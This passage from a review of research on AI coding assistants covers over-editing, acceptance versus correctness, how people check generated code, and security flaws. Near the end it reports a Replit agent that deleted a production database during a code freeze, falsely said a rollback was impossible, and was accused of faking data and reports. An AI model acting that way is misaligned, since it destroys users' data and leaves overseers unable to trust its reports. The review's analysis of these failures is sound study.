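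The researchers then tested whether newer models could work out a developer's intention from the developer's first change to a completion. They wrote 15 small Python problems with known solutions for the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69.

In one problem, the developer types `#` to start a comment above a line of code. The model should finish the comment, but DeepSeek undid the developer's change and rewrote part of the program. In 71% of their errors, the large models undid the developer's change and restored the original completion. They also changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, similar to the over-editing in Zhu's experiments. Small models trained on DECODE averaged 1.5 unnecessary line changes, but the best of them scored just 0.53.

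The 71% is a share of errors on a very small test, in which the two best models made only 12 errors combined. The models also had no written request describing the change. Still, a developer who corrects generated code by hand and then accepts another suggestion has reason to check that the correction is still there.

### Choosing between two answers

EDIT-Bench's requests came from an extension called Copilot Arena, and DECODE's data probably did too, because the models match. When a user accepts one of the two answers, the extension counts a vote for the model that wrote it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the extension's autocomplete feature, which offered 4.5 million suggestions from ten models over three months and received 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

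The order of the two suggestions was random, and both appeared at the same time so that a faster model had no advantage. Users typically took seven seconds to choose. When the suggestions took longer to appear, users were less likely to accept either one. A slower model can therefore have a lower acceptance rate even if its code is equally good.

The ranking by votes was almost unrelated to the rankings from three standard benchmarks, with correlations from −0.15 to 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with the ranking by votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena was 0.62. Each comparison covered at most ten models, so all these figures are imprecise, and even 0.62 could be due to chance.

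One reason for the mismatch is that the benchmarks contain different work from what developers do in the editor. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on websites and server programs with votes on algorithm problems, 31% of the results between pairs of models changed substantially, compared with only 7% between Python and other languages. Developers may also vote for code that looks right after a few seconds, and the researchers warn against treating preference as the only measure of quality.

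LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Code Editing Leaderboard and Insights* covers about 3,000 votes on instructed edits by six models. The median request was 34 characters, about the length of "remove the duplicates, keep order". Users tended to prefer models that wrote shorter answers, whereas earlier research on chatbots found a preference for longer ones. This is consistent with users disliking over-editing, but LMArena notes that the better models may have written less.

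### Corrections in conversations

Chat histories contain the developers' own words, which show more clearly why they were dissatisfied. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, collected 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor or Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. A language model labelled the messages, some of which fitted several categories:

- 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code, compared with 5.9% that asked for something new.
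- 24.0% reported a fault, often by describing a symptom, such as "table doesn't update until I refresh".
- 7.2% corrected code that ran but did not do what the developer meant. One such message was "Nope, still gray."
- 4.0% asked the assistant to check code or its output.

The 7.2% is the closest figure in these logs to a rate of silent failures, but it is a share of messages rather than edits and includes only failures that the developer noticed. Developers may have checked the code often even though they made few requests for checking, since they could read or run it without mentioning it.

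Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with agents for *SWE-chat*, from January to September 2026. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session and links it to the changes committed to the project. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in those commits. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents replaced about 8%. The team checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted pieces had not reappeared in any form.

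The figure was 44.3% in the dataset's April release, compared with 59.4% now. Agents may have improved since then, but the dataset also grew from 205 projects to 707 and now contains a smaller share of Claude Code sessions. Both figures are probably too high, because a session leaves no record if the developer throws everything away.

In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. The count includes developers who changed their minds, so not every objection was the agent's fault. A small language model classified the messages, and it agreed with human judges about whether a message was an objection in 79% of sampled cases.

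Work on user interfaces had an objection rate of 74%, one of the two highest among the 20 topics the team identified. Agents may be worse at this work, or developers may object more because they can see the faults. A lower rate of objections to other kinds of code therefore doesn't show that the code is better.

### Why acceptance is not correctness

Many companies record acceptance because it is easy to count. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* describes one company's logs, which mark each suggestion as accepted or not and store later changes separately.

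If the company in that 2026 paper counted only acceptances, a suggestion that a developer accepted and then deleted a minute later would still count as a success.

Measuring how much code survives avoids this problem, but developers may keep code they haven't read. In 41% of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. *SWE-chat* calls this vibe coding, a term that usually means making software by prompting an agent and running the result, while reading little or none of the code. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote part of the code themselves.

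The higher share could mean that the code was better or that developers examined it less. Results from a security scanner support the second explanation. The scanner flagged 0.47 new problems per 1,000 added lines in the vibe-coded commits, 0.15 where developer and agent both wrote code, and 0.12 where the developer wrote everything. These results are not conclusive, because the projects may have differed in other ways and a single rule about automated build scripts accounted for a third of all flagged problems.

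*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between acceptance and correctness more directly. It gave 55 students in a Java course an autocomplete tool that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion. For example, the tool might suggest `count--`, which lowers a counter, where the program needed `count++`, which raises it. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also tended to accept more of the planted mistakes, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is expected, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every mistake.

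The rate at which students accepted suggestions had almost no correlation (−0.10) with the number of tests their finished programs passed. Students could accept a mistake and correct it later, or reject it and still fail the task. The study covered only one exercise at one university.

Most of the people in the workplace logs could probably read the code they received. Google's users were professional developers, and those in *SWE-chat* worked on open-source projects. This is less certain for the people Tang and colleagues studied, because two thirds of the projects had only one contributor and the logs do not show how well that person could program.

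Deletions, corrections and complaints depend on someone noticing a mistake. If the organiser of the evening course accepted `sorted(set(names))` and never compared the list with the sign-up dates, the log would contain an accepted edit with no later changes or complaint, just as it would for a correct edit.

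## People who cannot check the code

How many mistakes stay in a program depends on how many the user notices, as well as on how many the model makes.

Let p be the share of an assistant's answers that are right, and c the share of wrong answers that the user catches. The share of requests that leave an unnoticed mistake behind is

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

If the assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who catches 80% of its wrong answers misses one per 100 requests (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01), and a user who catches only 20% misses four (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). Over 30 requests, the first user has about a 26% chance of missing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰), and the second has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.96³⁰). For the second user to miss only one per 100 requests without checking any better, the assistant would have to be right 98.75% of the time, which means making a quarter as many mistakes.

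These figures are made up for illustration. The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that users repair every mistake they catch without causing another. The results for 30 requests also assume that p and c stay the same and that mistakes are independent. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, since an assistant that has sorted the waiting list in one function may well sort it again in the next. Better models could also lower c, because if they stop making the mistakes that are easy to see, the remaining ones will be harder to catch.

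### What running the program reveals

Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025, depends on people being able to run code they can't read. Professionals sometimes vibe code too, for example to build a prototype quickly (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, *Vibe Coding in Practice*, 2025), but they can read the diff if something seems wrong.

For the organiser of the evening course, the faults from earlier examples differ greatly in how easy they are to find:

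| Fault | How the organiser could find it |
|---|---|
| The notice is off-centre | By looking at the page |
| The notice runs off the screen on a phone | By opening the page on a phone |
| The waiting list is in alphabetical order | By comparing it with the sign-up dates |
| O'Brien and Anne-Marie have disappeared from the list | By trying names with punctuation, or when one of them complains |
| Strangers can read the email addresses | Sometimes by opening the page without logging in, but not if the page loads the addresses without displaying them |
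| A visitor can forge an entry in the log | By knowing about the attack and trying it |
| Nobody can restore the list after a deletion | By trying to restore a copy |

Testing the code with the name "O'Brien" takes no knowledge of programming, but someone who thinks of apostrophes would probably have mentioned them in the request. The security flaws are harder to find, because the organiser would need to know that the attacks that exploit them exist.

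People react to failures they can see. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students and five professional developers build a web page with ChatGPT. The participants could program, but most of the students had little experience with websites. All of them could see the finished page while they worked, and had to reproduce 13 parts of it, including a table, a pop-up and a form that saved its contents to a file.

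The researchers counted 92 failed answers (58%), and 17 of the 26 participants gave up on ChatGPT. An unhelpful answer multiplied the odds of giving up by 11. Participants caused some of the failures themselves by skimming long answers and missing details. Six more professionals later did the same task with GPT-5.1, which was better at writing some pieces of code in one go but had the same kinds of problems over several steps.

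The 58% comes mostly from a 2023 model and from a much longer task than moving a notice. The participants' frustration was also useful. They could easily see that a table was missing when they compared the page with one that had it, so they were unlikely to accept the page as finished. But someone who asks for the duplicates to be removed has no finished list to compare with the result.

### How people say they check

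In early 2026, the team behind *Vibe Coding in Practice* surveyed 162 people who vibe code. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, compared three groups of 54: people with no programming training, novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median ratings for some of them:

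| Statement (shortened) | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differed significantly on the last two statements but not on the first two. Non-programmers are about as aware as professionals that the code may contain hidden problems, but they are less able to do anything about them. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap".

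About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it. The only people who said they never check were non-programmers. Practice at programming without AI seems to matter more than job title. People who spent more time on it checked more often, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for this and for AI use. Nearly half of the non-programmers (46%) never write code without AI.

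All these answers are self-reported, and professionals may take "checking" to mean reading the code, while beginners may take it to mean clicking through the page. The groupings are also somewhat unreliable, since 25 of the 96 people who classified their own experience twice, four weeks apart, chose a different group the second time.

The team's earlier review drew on 518 first-hand accounts and comments from 101 blogs, forum posts and articles. Of the 132 that concerned checking, 36% described skipping it, 29% described testing or editing by hand, 18% described trusting the code without verification, and 10% described asking the AI to check its own work. These percentages are a poor guide to how common each habit is. The researchers looked for accounts of vibe coding and left out experienced developers who had checked their code thoroughly, which made a large share of skipped checks almost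 inevitable. The accounts are more useful for showing how people skip checks. Even experienced developers described pasting an error message back into the tool and accepting whatever fix it produced.

Newer surveys suggest that people who can read code don't always check it thoroughly either. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. The developers said that checking code took up much of the time they had saved by generating it. Even so, all but one had at some time accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

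The near-unanimous answer about bugs is less alarming than it sounds, because even a developer who misses only one mistake per 100 requests, like the better checker in the example, has a 99% chance of missing at least one after 460 requests. The finding that developers who read carefully reported accepting fewer bugs is more informative. Seniority did not predict how well people understood the code. They understood it best when they had written it themselves or when it followed conventions their team shared.

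Scientists who program check even more informally. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from 2025, in which researchers described one recent task and how they had judged the result. The researchers mentioned running the code in 53% of the accounts, automated tests in 3%, and review by another person in 2%. The true share for tests may be slightly higher, because the team counted phrases such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code.

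Running the code is a weak check in research because the programmer often doesn't know what the right result looks like. Scientists who felt sure of their judgement did not reliably report different checking methods from those who felt unsure, but they tended to have more confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task alone. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

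The same person may check code carefully on one task and hardly at all on another. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 developers, each with at least three years' experience, who worked with agents on tasks they chose themselves. Nine, all working in their own field, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had picked unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code. They watched the program's output, rejected packages the agent tried to install, and in one case used a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step. These checks are still much stronger than most non-programmers could manage.

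Nearly all the researchers behind these surveys work at universities, and none work for a company that sells assistants. The best-known figures on trust come from Stack Overflow, a company that runs a question-and-answer site for programmers. Fawzy and colleagues report that in its 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools but only 33% of developers trusted their accuracy, so people evidently use code they don't trust.

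### Looking for mistakes and missing them

Non-programmers miss serious mistakes even when they try hard to find them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each participant reviewed eight analyses of a television company's sales. A model had written and run the code, but participants saw only a description of the method and the results. The researchers had corrected this description where it did not match the code.

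The conditions favoured careful checking. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Still, participants did not consistently notice any flaw, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot many of the flaws. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. In another, it recommended a level for a competitor's online advertising, which the company cannot control. Participants were better at spotting something wrong in the description than something missing from it. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although seasonal sales are a basic part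 of marketing.

The study had only ten participants and used a model from 2024, so it can't give a reliable catch rate. It does show that knowing the subject is not enough to catch errors. The organiser knows exactly how a waiting list should work but could read "removes duplicate names and returns the list" without thinking about the order.

Programmers did not do well in a similar test with code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 people who knew Python. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and stops the program if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions, which are shorter, instead of whole programs. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a model-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly.

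One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. This assertion about its result, `ret`, is wrong:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion compares this result with [1, 1], which keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so the correct answer fails the test.

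Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. This makes c about 0.49 in the formula. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description, a method that can miss a mistake in how the parts work together.

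Assertions are denser than most everyday code, and participants could not run them, so c may be higher in an editor. But c could also be lower, because participants were told to look for mistakes and about half of the assertions were wrong, while a developer who has just received 19 good answers may look less closely at the twentieth. Participants also rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions. The formula leaves out these false alarms, but in an editor they can lead a user to request unnecessary changes to correct code.

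Research on overconfidence goes back to the first generation of assistants. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, received an assistant based on OpenAI's early model Codex, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

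On four of the five tasks, participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it. One task was to add a student's name and age to a database. If a program pastes the name straight into its instructions for the database, an attacker can type a name that contains another instruction. Of the participants with the assistant, 36% wrote code with this flaw, compared with 7% of those without it. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Within the assistant group, participants who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones.

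The 7% is one person out of 14. Across all five tasks, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Codex was far weaker than today's models, which write safer code. The link between trust and insecure answers is the finding most likely to hold today, because people have little reason to check an answer they already trust.

Code from better models still needs security review. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers. They thought about security as they went along when they wrote code themselves, but mainly during review when they used an assistant. Someone who cannot review code misses that step and may not think about security at all.

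### Learning to check

A beginner might hope to learn to check code by working with an assistant. Novices in the 2026 survey were more likely than non-programmers to say they used vibe coding to learn.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers, most of them junior, who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, by completing two coding tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

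Participants with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though news reports describe it as a 17% drop. It was large for an experiment of this kind, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time on average.

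How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ reports that developers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, the participants chose how to use it, so the more knowledgeable or curious ones may have asked better questions.

Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, ran the trial and published a result that does not help its sales. The quiz came soon after the tasks, so it measured what participants had learned in one session, not over months of work. All of them could already program. There is even less reason to expect that practice with an assistant will raise c for someone like the organiser, who never reads the code.

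### Explanations, highlighting and a second model

Fawzy and colleagues asked their 162 participants what would make generated code safer and easier to trust, and people in all three groups wanted clear explanations and automatic warnings of mistakes. Assistants already explain their code readily, but the experiments give little reason to rely on those explanations.

Kaufman and Murali showed most of their assertions with a comment in ordinary English. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others left something out, added something or were wrong. Overall, the comments did not help people judge the assertions. With poor comments, the odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower than with good ones, yet people were more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). A reader who can't follow the code can't tell a poor comment from a good one.

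The layout of an explanation can affect whether people notice flaws. In a second study with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the descriptions into clearly separated steps. Eight of nine participants then noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with five of ten before. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each of the model's choices. With the alternatives, people found more flaws on four of the eight tasks but fewer on three, and only four of nine noticed the single price. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different statistical model, and one marketing manager wanted summary points and pictures instead.

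These groups were very small, but the pattern makes sense. "I tested a price of $1,000" is easy to compare with the request. "I converted the list to a set" would accurately describe the edit to the waiting list but mean nothing to the organiser. An example of the result, such as the tests that TiCoder's users confirm, avoids this problem because it needs no explanation of the code.

Another idea is to highlight code where the model was uncertain. Early interviews and observations suggested that programmers would welcome this. According to *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), programmers in one such study saw a wavy line under uncertain code and wanted to know why the AI was uncertain and what the alternatives were. The simplest way to choose what to highlight is by the model's own probability for each token. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which this did not change programmers'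 behaviour, though they note that marking likely errors can draw attention to those errors.

A low probability doesn't always mean a mistake. A model may split the probability between two equally good names for a variable, or give a high probability to code that misreads the request. If it nearly always sorts the waiting list, `sorted` gets a high probability and no highlight. Highlighting works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that a model can be confident about insecure code, which makes developers more likely to accept it. Most earlier research on calibration had tested whether code worked, not whether it was safe.

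A second model could also review the code, which would cost the user almost no effort. If it catches a share r of the mistakes that the user misses, the share that remains is

(1 − p) × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

With p = 0.95, c = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, half as many as without the second model. But r may be close to zero for mistakes that come from a vague request, because a reviewer given the same request may make the same wrong guess. Fawzy and colleagues found a commentator who similarly worried that people who ask a model to check its own mistakes get a false sense of security.

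Models are more useful reviewers when they have evidence the code's author lacked. In Guo's experiment with web pages, two models that received measurements from a browser each found 80 of 99 layout faults, with few false alarms. But reviewers can also cause harm. In one case, a reviewing model's question led an agent to expand a working change until it failed. No experiment has yet shown how much a second model helps people who can't read the code.

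### Two failures of whole projects

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with an agent from Replit, a service that creates and runs programs from written requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. On 18 July he posted that, during the freeze, the agent had deleted the entire production database, which held the live data.

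Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database. The agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. NDTV reports that he also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

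Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. The company began to separate the databases agents use during development from those with live data, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures don't require the user to read code, and they limit what a mistake can destroy, which matters most to people who catch few mistakes. A non-programmer who believed the agent's answer about the rollback might have given up on data that was still there.

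The other case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder had said he wrote none of its code himself. In early 2026, security researchers found that outsiders could reach private data in its database. The site worked normally for visitors while the data was exposed. Fawzy and colleagues report that practitioners have described similar faults in other vibe-coded applications, some of which did not check who a user was or what that user was allowed to see.

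Both failures involved more than a single short edit. Replit's agent had worked on a project for days with access to live data, and Moltbook was an entire website. An instructed edit that changes a few lines and waits for approval cannot delete a database by itself. Keeping the request short does not prevent such damage, because an agent with access to live data could delete a database after a three-word request.

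### Software that would not otherwise exist

For people who can't program, the realistic choice is often between flawed software and none. Non-programmers in the 2026 survey gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 to the statement that vibe coding lets them build things they could not have built otherwise, compared with 3 among professionals. The three groups differed more on this motive than on any other.

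Some of this software is useful at work. Some accounts that Fawzy and colleagues collected describe analysts and policy staff who built automations and public forms without waiting for their IT departments. Assistants also help people who can program but find the work physically or mentally difficult. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, one developer with a career of more than 25 years wrote, "I'm on disability, but agents let me code again".

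Much of what non-programmers make is also low-risk. In the 2026 survey, 65% of them used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects and 28% for work, whereas 69% of the professionals used it for work. A mistake in a hobby project may waste an evening of its maker's time. But 31% of the non-programmers had made web or mobile apps, almost the same share as the professionals (37%), and a mistake in an app can affect people other than its maker.
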